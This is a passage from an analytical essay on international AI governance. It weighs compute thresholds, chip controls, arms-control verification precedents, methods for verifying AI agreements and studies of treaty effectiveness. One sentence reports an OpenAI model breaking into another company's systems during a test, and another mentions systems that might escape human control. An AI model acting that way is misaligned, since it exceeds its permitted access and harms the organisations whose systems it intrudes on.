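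Thierer's claim that computing power is easy to obtain is no longer true for frontier AI. The largest known AI data centre has as much computing capacity as 1.5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI, and the cost of training frontier models rises 3.5-fold a year. But the claim becomes more accurate for older capabilities each year, because they get cheaper. His argument from rivalry would apply even to a narrow technology if it were valuable enough in war. His argument from lost benefits depends more on how broad the technology is, and it is much weaker against a rule that leaves most uses alone.

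### Could a narrower rule escape the problem?

Governments can keep a rule narrow by regulating only the most capable systems, with a threshold that rises as those systems improve. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) describes one such threshold, which would cover any new model trained with at least a tenth of the computing power used for the largest model so far. The number of developers covered might stay small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

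The drawback is that governments lose control of every capability as it ages. Epoch AI finds that the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, a new model as capable as today's largest would fall below the threshold after about 17 months, even if it needed the same computing power to train. By then, at Hanson's tenfold rate, a capability that once cost $1 billion would cost about $37 million.

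*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models how better efficiency lets smaller developers reach a capability that only the largest had before, while the largest move further ahead. Whether this spread matters depends on the danger. Older systems matter less if the worry is that one system will overpower all others. But a system that could help an amateur make a pathogen is just as harmful when it is no longer new, and more people can get it. The leaders may have built better defences by then, but a threshold doesn't ensure that they have.

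Hanson accepts that a moving threshold might make sense if only the most powerful systems could escape human control, since these might restrain the weaker ones. But he argues that a rule that greatly limits the most powerful systems won't stay narrow, because it also stops the threshold from rising, and more and more developers can then reach it as costs fall. He thinks even a rule that limited the most powerful systems very little would soon have to bind many nations.

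He is right about a cap, but his case against lighter rules, such as duties to report or test new models, is weaker. If the frontier keeps moving and the cost of reaching it keeps rising, these duties may apply to only a few developers for years. Enforcing a rule across many nations doesn't necessarily require a world government, since national authorities can do it, as they do with international aviation rules.

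Governments can avoid having to define AI by controlling a choke point, usually advanced chips. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) propose a "Compute Pause Button", which would prevent training runs above a set size through export controls, a register of chips and limits built into the hardware. They admit that better algorithms would soon make any fixed limit outdated, and suggest that experts revise it regularly, using tests of what models can do with less computing power.

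But to keep a capability out of reach, those experts would have to keep lowering the limit. A limit of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would have to fall to 10<sup>23</sup> within three years if training became ten times as efficient each year, but only to about 10<sup>25</sup> if efficiency doubled each year. Each reduction would bring more computers under control, which is the growth Hanson predicts. Controlling chips is also less effective once a developer has published a model for anyone to download. Gundlach and colleagues report that such models trail the frontier by a few months to a year. So even if inspectors could account for every advanced chip, chip controls would restrict new frontier systems much more than old capabilities.

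Governments could also regulate what people do with the technology instead of the technology itself. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) observes that bans and red lines have historically been more effective, though they require governments to specify the harm to avoid. One example it gives is a red line on using AI in the command of nuclear weapons, which is gaining support. A rule like this can stay the same when AI becomes cheaper, although more people may be able to break it. Thierer can support it too, since it gives up few of AI's benefits.

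Rules on uses don't control dangers that arise before anyone uses a system. For example, the OpenAI model that broke into another company's systems did so during a test. Such rules also work poorly against people who intend to break the law, unless governments can find those people in time. Nor does a list of forbidden uses address the main concern of people who fear superintelligence itself.

A government that accepts all of this might still want a rule that some projects will escape, because it could provide more time to prepare. Thierer attributes this reasoning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who would slow dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect against them. Thierer also finds it in the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months. If a treaty could reach every project that cost more than $1 million, it would control a billion-dollar capability for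 the two to six years in the table. This approach gives up on permanent control and requires a plan for what to do before the time runs out.

Hanson doubts that the time gained by a pause would be well spent. He sees little reason to think that researchers are close to dramatic gains in controlling AI, so a "pause" could last as long as regulators kept expressing concern. He adds that people learn to control things mostly by working with examples of them, which a pause would withhold. A defender could reply that researchers could still study existing systems. Even a short delay could also help without any breakthrough, because developers in a hurry make mistakes they already know how to avoid.

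A longer delay is harder to sustain because costs have more time to fall. In *AI 2040*, governments hold off superintelligence for ten years. If the cost of a capability started at $1 billion and fell tenfold each year, it would be 10 cents after ten years. If it fell threefold each year, it would be about $17,000. Costs would probably fall more slowly under a cap, but a ten-year delay needs them to fall much more slowly. Governments could try to slow the fall by restricting research as well as training, as Scher and colleagues' draft treaty does. They would then have to monitor researchers and their ideas as well as data centres, and so regulate an even broader class of activity.

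## Can states check compliance without exposing their secrets?

A government that limits its own AI will want proof that its rivals are doing the same. The most direct way to get it is to send inspectors into their data centres, but those buildings hold trade secrets and perhaps military ones. Weapons inspectors have faced the same difficulty for a century. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because monitoring that reveals enough to prove compliance may also reveal enough to help an enemy.

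They ask why rivals rarely agree to cut their armed forces. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, and two rivals could both make cuts, keep the same balance of power and save money. The usual explanation, that each fears the other will cheat, is incomplete, because a state could end its rival's fear by letting it inspect anything it liked. A full explanation also has to cover why states refuse to allow this.

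### How much inspection is enough, and how much is too much?

In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can secretly build a weapon, and another can respond by attacking or by arming too. Arming and fighting both consume resources, so both states would gain from a deal in which the first stays unarmed in exchange for concessions from the second. The first state keeps the deal if it expects to lose more than it gains by cheating.

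Suppose that keeping the deal is worth 10 more to the first state than being caught and punished, and that having a finished weapon is worth 50 more. Each year the state can spend 1 on a secret programme with a 10 percent chance of success. Its average gain is 10 percent of 50, minus the cost of 1, which is 4. But the state loses its 10 if the other side detects the programme, or if the programme succeeds, because a finished weapon soon becomes known. The deal therefore holds only if the chance of detection or success is at least 40 percent, which means monitors need about a 33 percent chance of detecting unfinished work. If the programme were twice as likely to succeed, they would need about an 88 percent chance.

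A state may be able to check compliance with its own spies and satellites. If it can't, the other state can admit inspectors. Coe and Vaynman show that, in their model, a deal would always be possible if inspectors learned only whether the inspected state was arming, however tempting it was to cheat. That state could widen the inspectors' access until they were nearly certain to detect any arming.

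Inspectors who check compliance also learn where a country is weak. With enough access, the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it learned than by keeping the deal. The other state expects this and refuses that much access. A deal needs enough access to deter cheating but not so much that it endangers the inspected state, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. Checking weapons requires more access when they are small, quick to build or similar to civilian products. Each visit also does more harm to a state that is secretive or keeps the weapons next to other secrets.

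### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

Coe and Vaynman test the argument on three sets of negotiations. The arms races involved account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes to build nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, but it kept obstructing inspectors. In 2003 the United States invaded, largely to end those programmes. Even without weapons programmes to hide, Saddam Hussein had a reason to obstruct inspectors, because inspections could reveal how he was protected. The palaces they wanted to search were big enough to conceal weapons work, but he also lived in them. The office that had hidden the weapons programmes also ran his personal security. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams, and the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Senior American officials took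 his resistance as evidence that he still had weapons.

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not aircraft or armies. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies and newspapers could follow the work and the naval treaties needed no inspectors. Aircraft were harder to check because a factory that made airliners could quickly switch to bombers. Inspectors could have checked aircraft production, as Allied inspectors had in defeated Germany, but Britain feared they would discover how low its own military stores were. The First Lord of the Admiralty called this the "bareness of the cupboard". If France had learned of the shortage, it might have stopped believing Britain's promise to defend it.

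During the Cold War, satellites could count missiles in fixed silos but could not keep track of intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed inspections of any missile-related site at any time. American officials then realised that Soviet inspectors would get the same access, and nicknamed the idea "Fruit Loops" because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The treaty the two countries signed in 1987 instead let each side watch the gates of one missile factory. The Soviet factory made both a banned missile and a permitted one with an identical first stage. In the appendix to their study, Coe and Vaynman describe how inspectors told the two apart by using an X-ray sensor to measure the second stage without opening the missile's canister.

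The sensor is an encouraging precedent for AI, since it let inspectors learn one fact and very little else. But Soviet politics also changed between the failed talks and the successful ones. Mikhail Gorbachev's government concluded that its generals opposed inspections mainly to hide disorder in their forces. The sensor may have helped only leaders who already wanted a deal.

Coe and Vaynman find ample evidence that officials worried about exposing secrets. It is harder to tell how many agreements this worry prevented, because governments can also use inspections as an excuse to avoid an agreement. The United States sometimes proposed inspections that it would not have accepted itself, confident that Moscow would refuse and take the blame.

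### Which technologies are hardest to check?

Jane Vaynman returned to the problem with another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, to study which technologies make it worst. Almost every technology is dual use to some degree, yet governments have managed to limit many of them. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) uses two properties to explain why some technologies are harder to limit than others.

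Distinguishability is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian use. It depends on what the technology looks like, how people develop and deploy it, and how quickly someone could convert a civilian version to military use. A warship has heavy guns and armour that a cargo ship lacks, while a military drone may look the same as a commercial one. Inspectors have to look more closely when the two uses are harder to tell apart.

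Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use a technology. Cheap technologies with many uses tend to be the most integrated. The more integrated a technology is, the more secrets an inspection puts at risk. An inspector at a nuclear power station learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft, but an inspector at a drone factory may learn about many weapons and products that the agreement doesn't cover.

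Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. Some changed over time, which gives 29 episodes.

| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | 2 episodes, including long-range missiles since 1970. Prospects are best, because checking is easy and reveals little. | 16 episodes, including warships, artillery and aircraft. States can agree if they avoid or restrict inspections. |
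| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | 6 episodes, including nuclear and chemical technology. States can agree if they accept close inspection of a narrow activity. | 5 episodes, including cyber weapons, drones since 2006 and space technology since 1970. Vaynman and Volpe call this the "dead zone". |

The record broadly fits these predictions. States reached agreements in both episodes in the top left. They also reached many agreements in the top right, relying on their own intelligence in eight instances and on restricted inspections in seven. After the Korean War, for example, inspectors could count weapons only at designated ports of entry. In the bottom left, states agreed on limits for nuclear, chemical and early biological technology, but not for early rockets, early firearms or hypersonic vehicles. In the dead zone, they agreed only on the Biological Weapons Convention, which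 has serious verification problems.

Five episodes is a small sample, and Vaynman and Volpe judged both the technologies and the outcomes themselves. Some of the technologies are also young, so governments have had little time to agree on them. The data mainly show whether states reached an agreement, which is a lower standard than whether the agreement worked. The theory is best supported where Vaynman and Volpe follow negotiations closely and can show what worried officials.

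### Why did the superpowers limit missiles but not anti-satellite weapons?

The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated over both long-range missiles and anti-satellite weapons in some of the same years. Because the same two governments held both sets of talks, comparing the talks helps show how much the technology mattered.

In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a missile freeze. American intelligence had already identified the main Soviet space-launch facilities, but the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. The United States asked to inspect both space and missile facilities, the Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

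Over the next few years, the two kinds of rocket became easier to tell apart. Both countries moved missiles into underground silos, while space rockets grew larger, kept using liquid fuel and took off from well-known sites. By 1971 American analysts could easily distinguish them. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries limited long-range missiles in the SALT I agreement of 1972 and again in SALT II in 1979.

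Space technology changed in the opposite direction. Early satellites did only a few jobs, and American intelligence could identify what most of them were for. In 1967, the superpowers agreed not to put nuclear weapons in orbit, without any inspections. By the late 1970s, both countries were developing or flying spacecraft that could manoeuvre close to other craft and dock with them. Such spacecraft could be used to repair a satellite or to sabotage it. Satellites had also become important to ordinary military operations and to businesses such as shipping.

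The Carter administration opened talks on banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but struggled to find a way for the Soviets to check this. They also suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. The talks had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, so the collapse in relations that followed can't explain the failure. The two governments were still able to sign SALT II, a treaty limiting nuclear arms, in June of that year.

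A second attempt, in 1981 and 1982, also failed. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a comprehensive ban would be impossible to verify, because some spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites. It said inspections might help but would disclose information that created "an unacceptable risk". A third attempt failed between 1987 and 1989. American officials wanted to inspect Soviet systems but would not accept the risks of allowing inspections at home. Yet the superpowers agreed to elaborate missile inspections in 1987 and again in the 1991 START treaty.

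Coe and Vaynman instead credit the success with missiles to better satellites, which let the United States count silos and submarines without entering Soviet territory. They say SALT I limited launchers rather than the missiles inside them because satellites could see the launchers. Vaynman and Volpe reply that satellites could already find the launch sites in the early 1960s, and that the 1971 intelligence estimate stressed how different the rockets had become. The Soviet Union also had fewer missiles in 1964, so a freeze then would have left it permanently behind, but it had caught up by the 1970s.

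If better satellites made the difference, better monitoring tools might do the same for AI. If the rockets had to change, governments would have to make permitted uses of AI look different from forbidden ones. The anti-satellite talks somewhat support the second explanation, which is Vaynman and Volpe's, because the talks failed despite better satellites.

### Is AI in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". The signs that an AI system is for military use will probably lie deep in its code, so inspectors would need access to its inner workings. But AI will also be part of many weapons and commercial products, and states will fear that even a limited inspection of one could reveal something about the others. Better knowledge of what AI can do would not remove either problem.

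The forecast for AI goes beyond Vaynman and Volpe's data, which cover weapons and the vehicles that carry them. They left out technologies that only support or improve weapons, such as microprocessors, electricity and communications, and most AI is of this kind. Including such technologies would have made the pattern look stronger, since most would fall in the dead zone and states have never agreed to limit them. Vaynman and Volpe excluded them because states had little to gain from limits. The same reasoning weakens the forecast for AI, because the absence of a treaty on electricity shows little about whether governments could agree to limit a technology they feared.

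Their theory also concerns agreements that restrict military uses and leave civilian ones alone. A cap on all training runs above a certain size would cover both, so inspectors would not have to tell them apart. In a footnote, Coe and Vaynman consider a similar deal for the 1930s. The great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military, and might then have needed only spies to check compliance, but they would have had to do without cars and lorries. A cap on the largest training runs would require a smaller sacrifice, because people could go on using existing AI, but they would lose whatever benefits more capable systems would have brought.

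A cap would solve only part of the problem. Inspectors would still need to tell a forbidden training run from permitted work in the same data centre, such as answering users' questions. They might also see the secrets of every company and government agency that used the building, and China is already unwilling to open its companies' models to outsiders. A cap would therefore move AI some way from the dead zone towards the position of warships, which are easy to recognise but surrounded by other secrets. States have often reached agreements on technologies in that position by limiting inspections.

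Vaynman and Volpe suggest that governments manage how states use AI, which others can observe, instead of limiting what AI they possess. As with other rules on use, the drawback is that governments can often respond only after the damage is done.

### How could monitors check an AI agreement?

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into four parts. Monitors must confirm that a developer did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that known data centres did no other large-scale work, and that there are no large hidden stocks of chips. A state that wants to cheat will choose whichever part is easiest to evade, so strong checks on three parts are worth little if the fourth is weak.

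*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assesses many of the same methods. Together, the two reports support roughly the following picture of which methods were ready when they were published.

| Method | Readiness | How a state might evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras | Possible at once, with access | Keep chips at undeclared sites |
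| Tracking chips from factory to disposal | Easier for new chips than for those already sold | Smuggle chips or fail to declare old ones |
| Reports from the chips themselves | Needs years of research and perhaps new chips | Hack the chips |
| Devices that read data passing between chips | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Disguise or encrypt the data |
| Power meters and similar sensors | Needs years of research | Hide a project within the margin of error |
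| Satellite images | Available | Build underground or spread chips over many sites |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Possible at short notice | Use a small, loyal team |

Scher and Thiergart would find hidden computing power by tracking chips instead of searching for secret data centres. Advanced chips come through a narrow supply chain, while developers are getting better at spreading one training run across many sites. Inspectors could count the chips in each data centre and use cameras to check that none leave. Future chips could also show their rough location by replying to servers in known places, because replies take longer to travel further. But anyone who extracted the secret key that identifies a chip could fake its location. Al Ramiah and colleagues would also make sellers of computing power check their customers' identities.

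Knowing where the chips are doesn't reveal what they are doing. Developers could declare their work, and random parts of it could be rerun on other computers to see whether the results match. Sensors could also measure how much power the chips use, so that monitors could check whether the declared work accounts for all of that power.

Even a small gap in monitoring could hide a large AI project. If monitors could account for only 95 percent of the work in a data centre with 100,000 chips, the other 5 percent could hide the equivalent of 5,000 chips running full time. That is enough for what Baker and colleagues call large-scale AI, which uses thousands of chips for several months. The largest data centre now has the capacity of 1.5 million chips, and the same gap there could hide the work of 75,000. Falling costs also let a hidden project of any size achieve more each year.

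Scher and Thiergart see promise in a simpler method, limiting the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry text to and from users, but not the much larger amount of data that chips exchange when many of them train a model together. Inspectors would need physical access but would not have to see any code. Permitted and forbidden uses would then require different hardware, much as space rockets used launch pads and missiles used silos. The method's weakness is that researchers keep finding ways to train with less communication between chips.

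### Can the checks protect secrets too?

Some of the proposed methods would work like the X-ray sensor at the Soviet missile factory. A chip feature called Confidential Computing lets two parties run a program they have both approved, using data that neither can see in full. One government could test another's model and learn only whether the model passed. Baker and colleagues report that Britain's AI Security Institute has tried out confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

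Checking compliance is much harder between rivals with skilled hackers than in a pilot among willing partners. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module with a high security rating. Hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after a chip is made, and replacing 4 million Nvidia H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate monitoring devices avoid some of these problems, because both sides could examine the design and technicians could attach the devices to existing chips. Baker and colleagues also propose small, jointly guarded data centres for checking declared work. The monitoring country would supply and protect the computers, while the inspected country would control what information left the building. Each side would still have to check that the other had hidden nothing in the equipment.

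Whistleblowers and interviews require no new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 to Gemini, not counting the many people who build data centres or make chips. Any of these people might reveal a violation. But a government could use a small, vetted team and keep it under surveillance, and it will need fewer people as AI takes over more of the work.

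Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, interviews and spying as three largely independent layers of protection. If each had a 50 percent chance of exposing a violation and they were fully independent, one violation in eight would escape all three. But a small, loyal team might evade all three at once, which could keep the chance of escape close to one in two. Technical checks are valuable partly because they fail for different reasons.

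Scher and Thiergart are hopeful that governments could verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. However, wider access exposes more secrets as well as making cheating easier to detect, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman describe. Most of the methods designed to protect secrets still need years of research. An early agreement would therefore have to rely heavily on inspectors, spies and whistleblowers. This would require more trust than a later agreement, even though governments would trust each other less at that point.

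Governments might accept intrusive inspections if they were frightened enough. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) suggests that fear of nuclear war led states to accept inspections they might otherwise have found too costly or intrusive. Fear of AI could do the same, but it would also make each government less willing to tolerate a small chance of undetected cheating.

Monitors have less time to detect cheating than they had with battleships. According to Finke, the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months. If a country already has a data centre, monitors would have only the few months that a large training run usually takes. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, when cheating can succeed quickly, monitors need a higher chance of detecting it in each period.

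Even a good system would miss some dangerous work, because none of the methods reliably covers projects that use few chips. These could include research on better algorithms or small-scale use of a powerful existing model. Baker and colleagues accept that such use may be dangerous. They see verification as a way to monitor the frontier while governments prepare defences, not as a permanent barrier.

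Governments can work on these methods before they agree on a treaty. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a dedicated programme at an American national laboratory, perhaps in collaboration with similar projects abroad. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes exercises in which experts try to evade the checks. Rivals would eventually need to take part, because a device that only one side has tested is unlikely to convince the other. American experts had to explain the missile sensor to Soviet negotiators in detail. Even after the treaty took effect, the Soviets complained that the sensor's images were several centimetres larger than the agreement allowed.

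## How often do treaties change what states do?

Even a treaty that inspectors can check may change nothing if the states that signed it would have behaved the same way without it. The broadest study of treaties' effects is *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022), by a team under Steven Hoffman, a global health law specialist at York University in Toronto. It found that trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects, but found no measurable success in any other field.

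### How did the review compare such different treaties?

Hoffman recounts in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes* that the team searched 11 databases and reviewed 24,096 records over ten years. It found 224 studies that measured a treaty's effect in numbers. Only about 82 of them gave enough detail for the team to combine their results, according to Hoffman's co-author Mathieu Poirier in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* The final analysis covered 53 treaties.

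One study might measure carbon emissions in tonnes and another the share of children at work, so nobody can simply average the results. *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants* (Hoffman, Hughsam and colleagues, 2016), the project's published plan, proposed dividing each effect by how much the outcome normally varies. Suppose that countries in a treaty emit 1 tonne less per person than countries outside it, and that emissions have a standard deviation (a measure of how widely countries differ) of 5 tonnes. The effect is then 0.2 standard deviations. A common rule of thumb counts 0.2 as small, 0.5 as moderate and 0.8 as large.

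Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the team converted results to Z-statistics for the published study. A Z-statistic is an effect divided by the estimate's uncertainty, and researchers usually treat a value of about 2 or more as statistically significant. If the uncertainty around the 1-tonne difference is 0.5 tonnes, the Z-statistic is 2. Four times as much data would halve the uncertainty, so the same difference would have a Z-statistic of 4. A Z-statistic is therefore better evidence of whether an effect exists than of how big it is.

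Down To Earth's *More harm than good* gives the number of treaties in each group and how many of them had enforcement mechanisms.

| Subject | Treaties | With enforcement | Measurable intended effect overall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | Yes |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | No |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | No |

Some non-trade treaties seemed to do harm. Countries that joined the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child had worse human rights practices and more child labour. By contrast, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization (WTO), was linked to less child labour.

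A separate review, *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, supports the result for trade. It combines 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds a positive effect on average, but the estimates vary widely and some are negative. If estimates vary this much for a large organisation with decades of trade statistics, a few studies of a security treaty are unlikely to settle whether it worked.

### Do penalties make the difference?

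Hoffman's team also examined four treaty features. Transparency rules require states to share information, oversight bodies monitor states, and complaint procedures provide a way to raise grievances. Enforcement mechanisms let a court, committee or other legal authority penalise a state, for example by fining it or expelling it from the treaty's bodies. Outside trade and finance, only enforcement mechanisms, of the four, were associated with better results.

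This fits Barrett's argument that treaties need credible penalties, but the evidence is thin. By Down To Earth's count, only two treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both concerned the environment. If those two did better for some other reason, such as an easier problem or richer members, the finding would have little support. Poirier and Hoffman nevertheless rely on these two cases to conclude that future treaties outside trade are unlikely to be worth the effort without enforcement.

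Many AI proposals concentrate on monitoring, so the result for transparency and oversight seems discouraging. But penalties only work if somebody can detect violations. The finding is consistent with monitoring being necessary but having little effect unless the states it catches face consequences.

Trade treaties worked whether or not they had enforcement mechanisms, possibly because a country can punish a trading partner by raising its own tariffs, even if no clause allows it. Governments have no equally simple way to punish violations of an AI treaty. A government could respond to a rival's forbidden training run with one of its own, but if the technology is as dangerous as both fear, it would also endanger itself.

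Treaties negotiated in smaller forums also did better. Poirier contrasts treaties among fewer than about five countries with those that hundreds sign, and suggests that members of a small group may feel more accountable or may already think alike. Seeking consensus among many countries can also weaken a treaty's text. This might favour a pact between the United States and China, although their views differ widely. The effects of forum and subject are hard to separate, because organisations such as the WTO mainly negotiate about trade. The WTO has more than 160 members, so a large forum doesn't rule out success.

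Studies found that treaties had their largest effects when states signed them, much smaller effects when states ratified them, and none when they came into force. Hoffman's team infers that treaties work mainly through the attention and persuasion that surround negotiations, and less through law. But a government may also sign because it has already decided to change course, in which case its behaviour would improve around then even without a treaty.

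### What would have happened anyway?

That alternative explanation is an example of the selection problem, which affects almost all research on treaties. States choose which treaties to join, so members differ from outsiders before the treaty has any effect. Suppose 80 of 100 countries have no interest in a certain weapon and join a treaty against it. The other 20 stay out, and 10 of them build the weapon. The treaty has changed nothing, even though half the outsiders have the weapon and no member does.

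Selection can also make a treaty look worse than it is. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, since they face few consequences for breaking them. If so, abuses will be common among members even if the treaty causes none. One study of the Convention against Torture concluded that states were less likely to torture a year after signing, while another concluded that signing made torture more likely. The legal scholars Chilton and Posner warn that features of the data can lead researchers to credit human rights treaties with improvements the treaties did not cause. When most countries join a treaty over the same decades that the world is changing for other reasons, few non-members are left to compare them with.

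Studies can also miss a treaty's effect, especially if the treaty is meant to prevent something rare. Suppose a treaty halves the yearly chance that a country starts a weapons programme, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Researchers who compared 50 members with 50 non-members over ten years should expect about 5 programmes among the members and 10 among the non-members. A gap of that size arises by chance often enough that most such studies would show no statistically significant effect. Combining studies helps only if they measure similar things, and the review had to combine studies of emissions with studies of torture and war.

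Hard problems may also lead to weak treaties. Governments that disagree deeply can often agree only on a text that requires little of them, and the failure of such a treaty is almost no evidence of what a demanding one would do. An optimist about AI can use this to discount the review, but a sceptic can answer that AI is one of these hard problems, so governments will probably produce a weak treaty.

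The review's biggest limitation for AI is its sample. None of the six subjects the review covers is technology. Security comes closest, but security, human rights, humanitarian crises and maritime issues together account for only 28 treaties. The review also excluded treaties between two countries, such as the missile agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union, which are among the closest precedents for an AI deal between the United States and China.

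### Is good compliance good news?

In the early 1990s, Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes, Oran Young and others were much more hopeful about treaties. They observed that states generally comply with their agreements and that punishment has little to do with it. They thought most violations come from vague wording, a government's lack of capacity or unexpected economic change. Their remedy was to clarify the rules, help the government comply and make everyone's conduct more visible. They argued that punishment is expensive, seldom hits the right target and might start a long exchange of retaliation.

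Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, accepted that compliance was high but doubted that it showed much about whether treaties change what states do. States choose their own treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating one that they expect to break. The paper compares the argument from compliance to that of a school board member who counts mistakes at school concerts to find out whether cuts to music teaching have done any harm. She finds as few in her own district as in one that made no cuts and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that an orchestra that rehearses less can choose easier music.

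To allow for this, Downs and colleagues ask how "deep" a treaty is, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe what states would have done, so they propose using either conditions at signing or the trend before then as a rough estimate. The choice can matter a great deal. If pollution has been falling by 3 percent a year, a treaty that requires a 20 percent cut over ten years is fairly deep compared with the level at signing, but it requires nothing beyond the existing trend, which would bring a fall of 26 percent anyway.

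They then use a model to show why deeper treaties need stronger enforcement. In the model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent if they did not cooperate. Deeper cuts bring both countries larger gains, but the gain from cheating grows faster. The threat of two periods of high tariffs is enough to sustain a cut of 5 percent, but even the threat of permanent punishment sustains a cut of only about 37 percent. Barrett doubts that states would carry out a permanent punishment that also hurts them. If they would not, the limit is even lower.

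The percentages depend on assumptions about tariffs, and the argument covers prisoner's dilemmas but not stag hunts. It therefore applies less to AI if governments come to see racing as dangerous even to the winner.

Their test is useful even without the model. If the leading developers had no plans to train a system above a certain size next year, they would all comply with a pact against such training runs, but the pact would have no effect. We could see whether it restrained anyone only when somebody wanted to exceed the limit.

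### Did the non-proliferation treaty stop anyone?

Nuclear weapons are a harder test because some states have badly wanted them. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to isolate the treaty's effect in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They listed 13 statistical studies, of which six linked the treaty to less proliferation and seven found mixed results or no significant link.

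*Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, explains why this question is so difficult. Some countries joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because they never wanted nuclear weapons. Others wanted them but gave in to pressure from allies or the offer of civilian nuclear technology. In a few, a later government may have regretted joining but feared what would happen if it expelled the inspectors. The treaty restrained only the last two groups, but all three look the same in the data, and a government with nuclear ambitions has every reason to hide them.

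Fuhrmann and Lupu used measurable characteristics of each country to estimate how likely it was to have ratified the treaty in each year. They then matched members with non-members that looked very similar on these measures. Among the matched cases, non-members had a 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, while members had a 1.14 percent chance, about a sixth as high.

Matching accounts only for differences researchers can measure. If members secretly wanted the bomb less than similar-looking outsiders, part of the gap between them comes from that, not the treaty. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that this hidden difference would have to be quite large to reverse their result, though a smaller one could still exaggerate the effect. CSIS calls their estimate the most credible statistical answer so far, but suspects that statistics may never settle the question. Nuclear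 programmes are also few and secret, so reclassifying a handful of them can change a study's findings.

Comparing members with outsiders can also understate a treaty's effect, because the treaty may influence outsiders too. According to CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, the NPT may work partly by reducing uncertainty about what other states are doing. A country that stays out may feel less need for a bomb if its neighbours join and it can see that they are not building one.

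The NPT also complicates the finding about enforcement. Hoffman's team looked for penalties that a legal authority could impose, and found none in any of the security treaties it analysed. But CSIS notes that some countries have been willing to back the NPT with sanctions and the threat or use of force. The countries that control the supply of advanced chips could likewise enforce an AI treaty that has no such penalties, at least against states that depend on those chips.

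### Can a forecaster turn these results into odds?

The review estimated average effects for groups of treaties and didn't count how many treaties worked, so neither one subject in six nor 20 treaties in 53 is a success rate. A group with no measurable average effect may contain some successes, and the trade group may contain failures.

The studies also cover only treaties that exist, so they leave out cases like anti-satellite weapons, where governments never reached an agreement. A forecaster therefore has to estimate separately how likely governments are to sign a treaty and how likely it is to work if they do, and the research in this section helps only with the second estimate. If a cap on AI development has a 20 percent chance of being signed by 2035 and a 50 percent chance of working if signed, the chance that it is both signed by then and works is 10 percent.

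The evidence gives good reason to put the chance that a treaty changes what states do well below the rate at which states comply with treaties, and lower still if nobody inside or outside the treaty is prepared to punish violations. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) is a reason not to put it near zero, even for a security treaty that limits something states want. The evidence doesn't support a more precise number, because the NPT is one treaty about one kind of weapon, and most of its members gave up something they had never possessed. A cap on AI would require the two leading powers to limit a technology they already have.

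## What happened when governments tried to control weapons technologies?

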